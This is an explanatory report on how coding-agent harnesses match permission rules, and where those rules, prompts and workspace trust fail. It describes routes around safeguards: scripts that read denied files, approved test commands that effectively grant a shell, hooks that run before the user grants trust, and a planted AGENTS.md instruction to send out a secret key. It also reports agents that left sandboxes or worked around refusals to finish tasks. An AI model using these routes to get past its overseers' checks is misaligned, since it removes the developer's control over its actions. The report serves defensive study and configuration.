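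The line is still a single tool call, so the harness can only run all of it or none of it. It applies the strictest outcome for any part to the whole line. The line runs without a prompt only if every part matches an allow rule or is in the read-only set. If the developer deletes the allow rule for the tests, the line raises a prompt even though `git status` is harmless. If any part is denied, the harness refuses the whole line, as with the earlier `git status && git push`. Deny and ask rules also apply to commands nested inside subshells, command substitutions and loops.

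Refusing whole command lines can be disruptive. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) examined seven weeks of research sessions in which Claude Code worked on a program that simulates fluid flow. Of the harness's 64 denials, 54 stopped a chain of commands in which only one part contained anything a rule guarded. A typical chain would have deleted the build folder, configured a new build and compiled it, but the rule against deletion stopped all three steps. Skipping only the deletion would have been unsafe, because the later steps would have run on old files. The figures reflect one researcher's rules and working habits, so the share may be very different in other projects.

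VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, also approves a compound command only if every part matches an approving rule and no part matches a rule set to `false`. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, a `false` rule requires approval but does not block the command, so it is closer to ask than to deny.

After splitting the line, Claude Code removes certain wrappers, which are commands that run another command under some condition, such as a time limit. The built-in list includes `timeout`, `time`, `nice` and `nohup`. It doesn't include launchers such as `npx`, so a broad allow rule for a launcher approves any command it launches. For wrappers such as `watch` and `flock`, Claude Code prompts in Manual mode unless a rule gives the exact command.

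The harness also handles variable assignments at the start of a command. An allow rule for `npm test` matches `NODE_ENV=test npm test` because `NODE_ENV` is on a list of variables that Anthropic considers safe. The rule doesn't match if the command sets a variable that isn't on the list. A variable can change what a program does, so approval of the plain command shouldn't automatically extend to the modified one. Deny and ask rules match regardless of which variable is set.

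#### The read-only set

Claude Code treats `git status`, `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find`, `diff` and some other commands as read-only, so they need no allow rule. Users can't edit this set, but they can add an ask or deny rule for any command in it.

A command's name doesn't show whether it only reads. For example, `find` normally lists files but can also delete them. Claude Code therefore checks the flags too, and in Manual mode it prompts for `find` with an unquoted `*`, which the shell could expand into a flag such as `-delete`. `ls *.ts` runs without a prompt because no `ls` flag writes anything. Claude Code also prompts for some combinations of read-only commands, such as `cd` followed by `git status` when `cd` moves to a different directory, because git can run scripts that the new directory supplies.

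In some other products, users can change this set of read-only commands, or the set can take precedence over their rules. Vibe Code, Mistral's coding agent, keeps its read-only commands in an ordinary allowlist. According to Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*, a user's own allowlist replaces the default one, so users must copy over any defaults they want to keep. In VS Code sessions that use the Copilot harness, the program can approve read-only commands before it evaluates the user's terminal rules. Such a command runs without a prompt even if the user wrote a rule that requires one, whereas in Claude Code the user's rule would apply.

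#### Redirects and commands that do not parse

An allow rule for `npm test` approves the command but not the file that receives its output, such as `logs/test.txt`. Claude Code checks that file as if the agent were editing it directly, using the `Edit` rules, the working directories and a list of protected paths that includes `.git`. Since version 2.1.257, it has also checked files redirected as input against the `Read` rules. Output sent to `/dev/null` needs no check because no file receives it. If a `cd` earlier in the line makes the target's location unclear, Claude Code prompts the user.

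In Manual mode, Claude Code also prompts when it can't fully parse a command, instead of treating the command as read-only. Any command longer than 10,000 characters raises a prompt for this reason, as does a trailing `&&`. Claude Code doesn't split `npm test &&`, so an allow rule for the tests doesn't approve it.

### Argument prefixes in Codex

Codex matches a rule against a command's list of words instead of its text. In OpenAI's description, `git status --short` becomes the list `["git", "status", "--short"]`, which is roughly how the operating system receives it. A pattern is also a list, with one word or a set of alternatives at each position. A command matches if its first words fit every position in the pattern, in order. Any words can follow.

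Codex matches whole words, so the pattern `["ls"]` cannot match `lsof`, a different program. In Claude Code, `Bash(ls *)` matches only `ls`, but without the space, `Bash(ls*)` also matches `lsof`.

Claude Code's patterns are more flexible than Codex's because a wildcard can go anywhere, but they are also easier to write too broadly. A developer might write `Bash(git * main)` to allow `git log --oneline main`. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* (May 2026) notes that the rule also matches `git push origin main`. Claude Code now warns at startup about allow rules with a wildcard before the subcommand. Codex patterns have no wildcard, so users have to name the permitted subcommands.

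The test examples in a Codex rule, labelled `match` and `not_match`, can show where a prefix stops applying. OpenAI's sample rule covers `gh pr view`, a command that displays a proposed code change on GitHub. Its `not_match` example is `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, which doesn't match because an option comes before `view`. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, describes these examples as executable test cases inside the policy file. The examples detect a pattern that is too narrow or too broad only for the commands the rule's author thought to include.

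Codex splits a compound command only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or a pipe. The example line contains a redirect, so Codex treats the whole line as one call to the shell, with the script as a single argument. Patterns that begin with `git` or `npm` then don't match it.

OpenAI calls this behaviour conservative. That is accurate for allow rules, because rules that allow individual commands don't let an unsplit script containing them run outside the sandbox. However, a rule that forbids one of the script's commands doesn't match either, so the session's approval policy and sandbox determine what happens. A Codex user who relies on a rule to forbid a command therefore also needs a suitable sandbox.

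### Whole strings in OpenCode

OpenCode uses a scanner to extract one or more command strings from a shell call, then compares each with the rules. A pattern has to match the whole string, so a rule for `npm test` doesn't match `npm test --watch`. In a pattern, `*` stands for any number of characters, `?` for exactly one, and everything else is literal. The pattern `npm test *` matches `npm test` with or without arguments.

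The default scanner uses tree-sitter, a parsing library. OpenCode also offers an experimental replacement, which returns an error when it can't analyse a command. OpenCode does not treat this error as a permission denial, and it does not fall back to tree-sitter.

Zed uses regular expressions, which can match anywhere in a string unless the author anchors them to its start or end. The pattern `rm` would match "storm", so Zed recommends adding word-boundary markers.

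When a user answers a prompt with "always allow", the harness saves a rule that can be broader than the approved command. In OpenCode's source code from July 2026, Barbaste and colleagues found a table of about 130 entries, generated by a language model, that gives the number of words of the command to keep. The table keeps two words for `git` and three for `npm run`. Approving one commit therefore saves `git commit *` rather than `git *`, which would also allow pushes. For compound commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five.

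### File paths and links

Path rules depend on where a pattern starts. Claude Code has four forms:

| Form | Starting point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `//path` | Root of the file system | `Edit(//tmp/scratch.txt)` |
| `~/path` | The user's home directory | `Read(~/.zshrc)` |
| `/path` | A directory associated with the settings file | `Edit(/docs/**)` |
| `path` or `./path` | The current directory | `Read(.env)` |

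A single slash at the start of a pattern is easy to misread, because on Unix systems it normally marks an absolute path. In a project's settings, `/docs/**` means the `docs` folder in the session's main working directory. In the user's personal settings, it means the `docs` folder in `~/.claude`. A deny rule for `Read(/secrets/**)` in the personal settings therefore protects `~/.claude/secrets` but leaves the `secrets` folder of every project readable.

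A rule applies only within the directory where its path pattern starts. The deny rule `Read(.env)` covers `.env` files in the current directory and all its subdirectories, but not in the parent directory. `Read(//**/.env)` covers `.env` files anywhere in the file system.

In Claude Code's path rules, `*` matches within one folder or file name, and `**` matches across folders. OpenCode's `*` also matches slashes, so `packages/docs/*.mdx` includes files in subfolders of `docs`, while in Claude Code it covers only files directly inside `docs`. A developer who copies an allow rule from Claude Code to OpenCode can therefore grant more access than the rule gave in Claude Code.

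In Claude Code, a pattern with a single folder name, such as `src/**`, matches at different depths depending on the type of rule. An allow rule covers only the `src` folder in the current directory, while a deny or ask rule covers folders of that name at any depth. Permission to edit `src/**` therefore doesn't extend to a copy of another project's `src` folder under `vendor`, but a deny rule for `secrets/**` also protects nested `secrets` folders.

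#### Why links need two checks

A symbolic link is a file-system entry that points to another path, so a file behind a link has at least two paths. Claude Code checks rules against both the path the agent requested and the path where the file is stored. An allow rule applies only if it matches both paths, while a deny rule applies if it matches either.

Suppose a developer allows reads in `./project` and denies reads in `~/.ssh`, which holds private login keys. The project contains a link, `./project/key`, that points to one of those keys. Claude Code checks both the link's path and its target, and it blocks the read because the target is outside `./project` and inside `~/.ssh`. An allow rule must match both paths. Otherwise, any link in the project would extend the permission to wherever it pointed, and a downloaded repository can contain links that the developer has never looked at. A deny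 rule needs to match only one path because the contents are the same under either name.

A link could change after the permission check, so when Claude Code's file tools open a file, they confirm that the path still leads to the approved location. If they can't determine where a path leads, for example because its links form a loop, they refuse the operation. The path in a rule can also contain a link. On macOS, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`, and until version 2.1.268, a deny rule for `//etc/**` did not apply to a file requested through `/private/etc`.

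OpenCode resolves explicit paths outside the project to their real locations before it compares them with the rules. By default it allows access to these paths without a prompt, so a user who wants the agent to stay inside the project has to add a rule for `external_directory`.

### Host names

Claude Code's `WebFetch` rules match the host name in a requested address. `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` covers only that host, and `*.example.com` covers its subdomains at any depth but not `example.com` itself. In most other positions, a wildcard cannot match a dot, so `example.*` matches `example.org` but not `example.attacker.com`, which ends in a domain an attacker could register.

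Codex's permission profiles, a beta feature, use slightly different patterns, in which `**.example.com` covers the main domain and its subdomains. These patterns control which connections sandboxed commands may make, while a `WebFetch` rule by itself restricts only the fetch tool.

A host rule works well for a fetch tool because the harness receives the address as a separate input. Finding the address inside a shell command is much less reliable. Anthropic warns that shell patterns "that try to constrain command arguments are fragile", citing a rule meant to limit the download program `curl` to GitHub. It suggests denying network programs in the shell and letting the agent fetch pages through `WebFetch`, with a network limit in the sandbox if the restriction must hold. Zed compares its patterns with the full URL, so an unanchored pattern for `github.com` can also match a URL that contains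 that text but points to another host.

### Why text does not determine effect

Anthropic states that a deny or ask rule for a command covers the form in which Claude usually writes it and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Microsoft describes terminal approval in VS Code as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", partly because its parsers can miss some subcommands.

Developers use command rules to prevent certain effects, but a rule can only describe a command's text, which does not determine what the command does. The script behind `npm test` can change while the command stays the same, and a command's effect can also depend on the current directory, environment variables and the files that a wildcard expands to. Different commands can also do the same thing, because a shell is a programming language.

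Better parsing reduces this gap by removing wrappers and checking nested commands, so that one rule covers more texts. But covering every text with a given effect would require predicting the behaviour of arbitrary programs, and Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a general method for doing that. The problem extends to paths inside commands. Mistral notes that Vibe Code's shell tools check paths written in a command but not paths that a script builds while running. Zed's *Sandboxing* calls tool permissions "of limited use" when the agent needs to run a complicated script.

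Roy tried to close the gap by adding rules to a deny list meant to keep the agent from reading one directory and one file. Over five weeks and four revisions, the list grew from 14 rules to 586, and the number of distinct command names in it rose from 10 to 145.

The revisions added 118, 13, 4 and then no new command names, but the last revision still added 30 rules because fifteen commands that the list blocked for the directory were not blocked for the file. Each rule named one command and one target, and the syntax had no way to require the same protection for the directory and the file. Even a consistent list of forbidden commands permits every command it omits. Roy concludes that "matching a command string does not mediate a file open".

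### What matching does well

Removing a whole tool avoids the problem of interpreting text. In Claude Code, a deny rule with only a tool's name, such as `WebFetch`, removes that tool from the model's context, so the model can't call it, though the agent may still be able to download pages through the shell. A rule such as `Bash(rm *)` leaves the shell available and blocks only the calls that match. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* likewise distinguishes making a tool available from approving one use of it. A developer can deny the tools of every MCP server with `mcp__*`. Claude Code ignores the same pattern in an allow rule, because an allow rule must name the server before it can use a wildcard.

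Rules for particular commands are useful against ordinary mistakes. An agent that wrongly decides to publish its work will usually write a plain `git push`, which a deny rule will block. The protection is weaker after the first refusal because the model may then try another approach.

Roy's records confirm that such rules block actions during normal work. Of the 64 denials, 26 came from rules on destructive commands and 28 from rules that kept the agent within a boundary, such as a single directory on a remote machine. Five of the denials were deliberate tests. The counts don't show how much damage the rules prevented, since a destructive command can be routine, such as deleting a build folder before a rebuild.

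Allow rules can save time with little risk if they name specific, harmless commands. OpenAI (2026) describes rules for its own staff that let Codex list and view GitHub pull requests, and inspect servers with the `get`, `describe` and `logs` subcommands of `kubectl`, without approval and outside the sandbox. If one of these patterns is too narrow, the agent has to ask for approval or work inside the sandbox.

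Claude Code similarly limits saved approvals by offering "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything that answer would permit.

In Manual mode, an allow rule that fails to match usually causes an extra prompt. A deny rule that fails to match can also lead to a prompt, if the command isn't in the read-only set and no allow rule covers it. In `bypassPermissions` mode, the command runs without a prompt.

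## Where rules give false confidence in containment

Suppose a developer runs Claude Code in Manual mode with the sandbox off. They deny `Read(.env)` because that file holds the project's passwords, and allow `Bash(npm test *)` so that the agent can run the tests without asking. Claude Code also prompts before its file tools access anything outside the project folder. Even when every rule works as documented, this setup doesn't guarantee that the agent can't see the passwords, that it can only run tests and inspect files without approval, or that it can't change files elsewhere on the machine, though the developer might assume it does.

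### A deny rule on a file

A rule such as `Read(.env)` doesn't cover a script that opens the file itself. According to Anthropic's permissions page, it also doesn't cover a recursive shell search of the folder, because the command doesn't name `.env`.

The agent can expose the passwords in `.env` without trying to get around the rule. Many web applications load the file when they start, so the project's own tests may read the passwords. If a failing test prints its configuration, the harness adds that output, including the passwords, to the conversation.

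Rules also leave gaps among the built-in tools. A `Read` denial stops the Edit and Write tools from changing the same path, but it doesn't stop the tool that edits notebooks. The developer has to add an `Edit` denial to block that tool.

Some files and rules that look like restrictions have no effect. Claude Code ignores a `.claudeignore` file, although the name suggests that it works like `.gitignore`. It also skips any MCP rule in a settings file that contains parentheses, so a rule written to deny one particular use of an MCP tool doesn't block it. A misspelt tool name in a deny rule usually triggers a warning at startup, but Claude Code exempts names that contain an underscore. Every MCP tool name contains one, so a developer who mistypes the name in an MCP deny rule will probably find out only by testing the rule.

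A file tool can also have effects beyond the file. On Windows, looking up a path on a network share can send the user's credentials to the computer named in the path. In version 2.1.292 and later, Claude Code's file-reading tools prompt the developer before using such paths in Manual mode, even if they have allowed the whole `Read` tool.

### An approved test command

Allowing `npm test` approves whatever code the tests contain when they run, and tests are among the files that a coding agent edits most. If the developer also selects `acceptEdits` mode, which approves edits inside the project, the agent can write any code into a test file and run it with the developer's full rights, without a prompt at either step. Together, these two narrow-looking permissions come close to giving the agent an unrestricted shell.

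Deny rules don't close this gap, because the harness never sees a `git push` that a test script runs.

Project files other than tests can also run code. Docker warns users of its agent sandboxes about files that "execute implicitly during normal development", including Git hooks, editor task settings, Makefiles and the scripts in `package.json`. Git hooks are especially easy to miss in a review because they are stored inside `.git` and don't appear in `git diff`.

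Allow rules for environment runners such as `devbox run`, which start a command inside a prepared environment, are as broad as the launcher rules described earlier. Anthropic advises developers to include the inner command in the rule, as in `Bash(devbox run npm test)`. That limits the agent to the test command but doesn't restrict what the tests do.

### A prompt at the edge of the project

In an earlier version of its security page, Anthropic described the project folder as containment, with write operations "strictly confined to the project scope, creating a clear security boundary". On the current page, Anthropic explains that "the boundary is a permission prompt", which doesn't confine a shell command once the user has approved it.

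The command a developer approves may not show where the program will write, especially if the program chooses its own paths. A package manager may keep a cache in the home directory, and an installer may change settings for every project on the machine. The developer sees no second prompt when the program writes outside the project, so a session without such prompts is not evidence that the agent stayed inside it.

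The protection that rules give also depends on the permission mode. In `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code skips the prompts, even for writes to `.git` and to its own `.claude` folder. Anthropic tells users to select this mode only inside a container or virtual machine, which limits what the agent can reach when the prompts are off.

### OpenCode's starting permissions

A user of OpenCode who writes no rules gets very few prompts. According to OpenCode's documentation for version 2, every agent starts with four rules, which the harness reads in order:

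1. Allow every action on every resource.
2. Ask before reading a file whose name ends in `.env`.
3. Ask before reading files such as `.env.local`.
4. Allow reading `.env.example`, which normally holds placeholders.

Edits, shell commands and web requests therefore run without a prompt, as do reads and edits outside the project. A developer used to Manual mode in Claude Code could easily take the lack of prompts to mean that the agent has done nothing that needed approval.

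The `.env` prompts also protect less than they appear to, because they cover only the read tool. OpenCode checks shell commands against its shell rules, and the first default rule allows every command. Printing the file with `cat` therefore raises no prompt, whereas Claude Code would apply a `Read` denial to the same command.

OpenCode ships several agents that add their own rules to this base. Their names suggest stricter limits than some of them have:

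| Agent | Edit tool | Shell tool | Starting sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| `build` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| `plan` | Only for files under `~/.opencode/plan` | Allowed | Allowed |
| `general` | Allowed | Allowed | Denied |
| `explore` | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

The `plan` and `explore` agents can't use the edit tool on the project, but both have a shell that can change the same files. Unless the user adds shell rules, whether they change the code depends on the model.

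Custom sub-agents raise a similar problem. An example configuration in OpenCode's documentation defines a sub-agent called `reviewer`, described as "Review code without changing it", with a rule that denies edits. The configuration also has a global rule that asks before most shell commands. A user who copies only the `reviewer` definition gets an agent that can still rewrite the code through the shell without asking.

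A sub-agent can also have more access than the agent that started it. A custom sub-agent gets the base policy, then the global rules, then its own rules, but not the main agent's rules. If a user denies the shell only in the main agent's rules, expecting this to cover its sub-agents too, the main agent can still run commands through a sub-agent. A denial in the global rules covers both unless a later agent rule overrides it, and a hard denial in the separate policy list covers both regardless of the agents' rules.

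### Rules and programs that come with a repository

A repository can contain permission rules, hooks, MCP server declarations and instructions for the model, all written by a stranger. For this reason, many products have a feature called *workspace trust*, which holds back some of a folder's configuration when a user first opens it, until the user confirms that they trust the folder.

Products differ in what they block in an untrusted folder. CoCo Desktop, a desktop agent from the data company Snowflake, ignores the folder's hooks, MCP servers, sub-agents, skills and instruction files, and the agent can't access the folder's files. However, adding a folder to the product's Agent Manager trusts it automatically. Claude Code holds back a repository's allow rules, as described earlier, and asks separately about MCP servers declared in the project's `.mcp.json` file. Anthropic notes that this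 file doesn't list every server a session can load, because plugins and settings outside the repository can add others.

Asking whether the user trusts a folder protects them only if the harness waits for the answer before processing the folder's contents. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received vulnerability reports about Claude Code, three of which involved code that ran before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, a developer cloned a repository to review a proposed change, and the repository's settings file defined a hook. Claude Code read project settings during startup, so it ran the attacker's hook before it displayed the trust question. In the other two cases, the harness also processed input from the folder before the user had trusted it.

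Anthropic fixed each case by not reading or running project configuration until the user accepts. It advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and listening for local connections with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

The fix corrected the order of events, but the developer still has to decide whether to trust the folder. If they accept without reading the settings, the same hook can then run. The decision is awkward for someone reviewing an unfamiliar repository, because they opened it to find out what it contains. Claude Code also saves the acceptance for each directory, except when it starts in the user's home directory, and the contents of a trusted project can change the next time its code is downloaded.

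In an example from Zed, a maintainer asks an agent to review a contributor's change that includes a modified `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions that many agents load. The new text includes an instruction to send a secret key to an attacker's server. The maintainer may have trusted the project long before the change arrived, but trusting a folder doesn't make the text in it safe to follow.

When nobody is present, an agent may skip the approval prompt. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026) points out that Claude Code can't ask about a project's MCP servers in non-interactive runs or in sessions started through the Agent SDK, so it loads them without approval. This is a particular risk on build servers that run an agent on code from outside contributors. An organisation can block individual MCP servers by name, but only those it already knows about.

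These problems affect more than one company. Five security advisories published between 13 and 16 October 2026, covering four coding agents and one development kit, described ways for code to run without the approval or permission check users would expect.

OpenCode's *Security* puts malicious configuration files outside the scope of its vulnerability reports because "users control their own config". That is reasonable for a file in the user's home directory, but less convincing for a cloned repository, where a stranger may have written the settings. Under last-match evaluation, those settings can loosen the user's own rules.

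### How often projects declare rules

In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) collected 10,008 public GitHub repositories containing 6,145 configuration files for coding agents. Only 31 of those files (0.5%) declared permissions, compared with 33% of the 24,436 files in the sample that configure GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code automatically.

The gap is large, but the figure for agents is rough. Agent permissions have no standard syntax, and six of the 37 declarations that Madatha's parser first found were false matches. With so few true matches, missing even a few declarations would change the result considerably. The comparison is also uneven. Many of the files are written instructions, such as `CLAUDE.md`, where Claude Code doesn't look for permission rules, and public repositories don't include the rules in a developer's personal settings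 or a company's managed settings. The study therefore can't establish how many developers work without rules, but it suggests that someone who clones a project will rarely get restrictions with it.

In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined what the declarations allow when they exist. They scanned 3,171 repositories, of which 2,660 were working setups with at least two kinds of agent component. The other 511 were collections of skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teach an agent a particular task.

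| What the scan found | Setups | Share of all setups | Share of setups with the relevant component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP package with no fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Skill that preapproves broad use of tools | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Settings that allow broad execution | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| Any of these | 409 | 15.4% | – |

The allow rule `Bash(python:*)` approves every Python program, including those the agent writes itself, even though it looks like permission for one tool. A skill's preapproval in Claude Code lasts only until the user's next message, and deny and ask rules still apply.

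Users can also have false confidence in an MCP server they have already approved. If a project names the server's package without fixing its version, the code may have changed since they approved it. Remote servers have the same problem because their operators can change a tool at any time after approval, as Anthropic notes.

The scan measured declarations, and Kapner and colleagues didn't test whether any of them led to harm. Some of the setups may run inside containers, where a broad grant can be sensible. The sample also favours repositories that advertise their agent tooling. But the search for broad grants left out some git permissions and some build tools that run code, so it missed some rules that can lead to arbitrary code execution.

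Even the researchers misread some rules at first. Their scanner treated wildcard rules for `find` as broad execution grants, because `find` can start other programs. Claude Code doesn't let a wildcard rule approve that use, so they removed 62 findings. A second program they had written to check the scanner contained the same error. The meaning of a setting can also change between releases. Claude Code has ignored `bypassPermissions` in a project's settings since version 2.1.257, so the same line can be dangerous in an earlier version and have no effect in a later one.

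### What vendors promise

OpenCode's security policy describes its permission system as "a UX feature" that helps users stay aware of what the agent is doing. The system is "not designed to provide security isolation", and the policy tells users who need isolation to run OpenCode in a Docker container or a virtual machine. Because OpenCode has no sandbox, it doesn't accept reports of "sandbox escapes" as vulnerabilities.

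Zed had detailed rules for its terminal tool before it added a sandbox, which it turned on by default in version 1.14. Zed explains in the announcement that a user can forbid any command that matches `git .*`, but an agent trying to change the `.git` folder could still start git through another shell, hide the command in a variable, put it in a script, or edit the files with Python. Zed concludes that no set of rules can achieve what the sandbox does, because the sandbox blocks the write itself.

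That argument follows from the limits of text matching, regardless of how common attacks are. Zed kept its rules anyway. It says they "work well as a guideline when dealing with a well-aligned agent" but fail against even a slightly sophisticated attacker.

### The case for rules

The best reply to these criticisms is that most coding sessions involve no attacker. Roy's records of normal research suggest that rules on particular commands work well against a cooperative agent's ordinary mistakes.

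A cooperative model is probably more likely to work around a rule when its task gives it a reason to look for another route. An agent repairing `auth.ts` has no need to push, so it will probably accept a refusal and report that the repair is ready. An agent investigating why a login fails has good reason to read the configuration in `.env`. If the harness refuses the read, the agent may write a short script that prints the settings, without intending to defeat the developer's rule. Anthropic's account of models that left a sandbox to finish a task suggests that helpfulness alone can produce this behaviour.

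Rules can also distinguish between actions that external isolation may treat the same. A network limit that lets the agent download code from GitHub may also let it upload code there. A deny rule on `git push` blocks the usual way to upload without affecting downloads.

A rule can contain the agent when the tool it governs is the only route to what it protects. Suppose a company runs an MCP server that holds the password to a customer database, and the developer allows its query tool but denies the tool that changes records. If the agent has no other access to the database and the query tool is read-only, the harness checks every request that could change a record. But if the password is in a file on the laptop where the agent runs, an agent with an unrestricted shell can read it and connect to the database directly.

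## Who answers when a rule says ask

When an ask rule pauses a tool call, the answer may come from the user at the terminal or from a *reviewing model*, a second language model that answers in the user's place. A user can also answer future prompts in advance by choosing "always allow". The rule's effectiveness depends on the judgement of whoever answers, regardless of how a product ranks ask against allow and deny.

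### What an approval rate measures

Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's telemetry. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The company sees these numbers as a sign of *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are inattentive. Suppose a share *h* of prompts should be refused, and a user refuses a fraction *c* of those and approves everything else. The approval rate is then 1 − *hc*, so a rate of 93% means that *hc* is 0.07. The user could have refused every bad prompt, if 7% were bad, or only one in five, if 35% were. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which an attentive user would also approve.

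Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Users clearly do reject some proposals, but a plan gives them more to disagree with. A developer may reject a plan because they prefer another design, but they have little reason to object to running `npm test`.

Researchers can plant a bad request so that they know the right answer is no. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace the command in one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more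 prompts.

This is much better evidence of inattention than the telemetry, though the 13.6% may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, but people who click quickly may also be the ones who reach 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same experiment, and a reviewer that blocks more of everything will also catch more dangerous commands.

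Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own modes, so the gap may partly reflect differences in the users or their tasks.

Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise the run as a whole and step in when it goes off track. That can work when an agent is slowly rewriting the wrong module, but it is little use against a command that uploads a password, because the command finishes before anyone can interrupt it.

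### What developers say they do

For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They asked respondents how carefully they reviewed the code an agent wrote and how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, which was not a statistically significant difference. A team therefore can't assume that its careful code reviewers are also careful with permission prompts.

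The share of developers who often approved actions without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of changes to code, looked more closely at four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often people used agents and how long they had used them.

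These habits are self-reported, and approving a familiar, harmless action without studying it can be sensible. The sample also wasn't representative. The researchers recruited partly through social media and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and other doubtful responses.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Most checked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges (77%) or was unexpected (64%). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

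Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. In most harnesses a refusal covers one call. A user who refuses to let the agent read a password file may want to block only that read, or anything that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users say which they mean.

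#### When reading the prompt isn't enough

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports in which coding agents had damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. Most reports had more than one cause. The model contributed to 168 and the harness to 218.

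Public complaints show how review fails, but not how often agents cause damage, because nobody reports the sessions that went well. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. A user could read the whole prompt and still not know what the script would do, so reading prompts more carefully would not have prevented all of the 31 cases.

YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, lets a command run but holds back its changes to files until the user reviews them. If a program tries to read a sensitive file, such as a private login key, YoloFS blocks the read and asks about that path. The user then decides about a named file instead of guessing what a build command will touch. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as before, about 99% of the time, and interrupted the user less.

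#### Rules that postpone the decision

People who write their own permission rules may still have to decide on individual actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared approval of each action, automatic review by a model and rules that participants wrote in advance. The 113 participants had no professional software background, and the actions involved products such as email and payments. Participants who wrote rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

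Under those rules, agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond the participants' requests. Participants had approved 133 of them at a prompt, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. This group also approved such actions at the highest rate of the three. Developers might write better rules for their own tools, but ask rules added as a precaution may still fail, because each one adds a prompt where the same person has to notice the bad request.

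### How one answer becomes a lasting rule

A saved approval extends the user's answer about one command in one situation to every later call that matches its pattern.

In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks Codex to replace a word in a file one folder above the project. Codex displays a shell script that checks whether the file exists, edits it in place with `sed -i` and searches it for the result. One answer it offers is "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". A user who picks that answer to fix one word would also approve in-place edits to other files. Because Codex runs allowed commands outside the sandbox, those files could be anywhere the user's account can write.

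How much a saved approval covers depends on how the product builds the pattern, as OpenCode's table of command lengths shows. Some products also let the user choose how long an approval lasts. Salerno and colleagues note that GitHub's Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish a one-off approval from one that lasts for a session or longer.

Rules that people write by hand are often very broad. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had manually created an allow rule for the shell. It found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allow nearly as much. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of users with a shell rule. In addition, 25% of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode.

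Saved approvals accumulate because users add rules to stop unwanted prompts, while an overly broad rule causes no inconvenience that would make them remove it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found runtime approval in 15. It observes that "always allow" and session-wide approvals keep widening what an agent may do, with "no principled shrink-back mechanism". To narrow those permissions, a user has to find and delete the old rules.

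A history of approvals is also a poor guide to what a user wants. Salerno and colleagues' participants approved familiar requests out of habit or because they had a deadline. A product that learned from those answers and began approving similar requests automatically could create lasting rules from approvals that users gave only because they were tired of being asked.

### How a reviewing model decides

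In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model reviews only some of the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version whose classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier doesn't review file reads, file searches, edits inside the project or calls that match a narrow allow rule. It reviews everything else, including other shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project.

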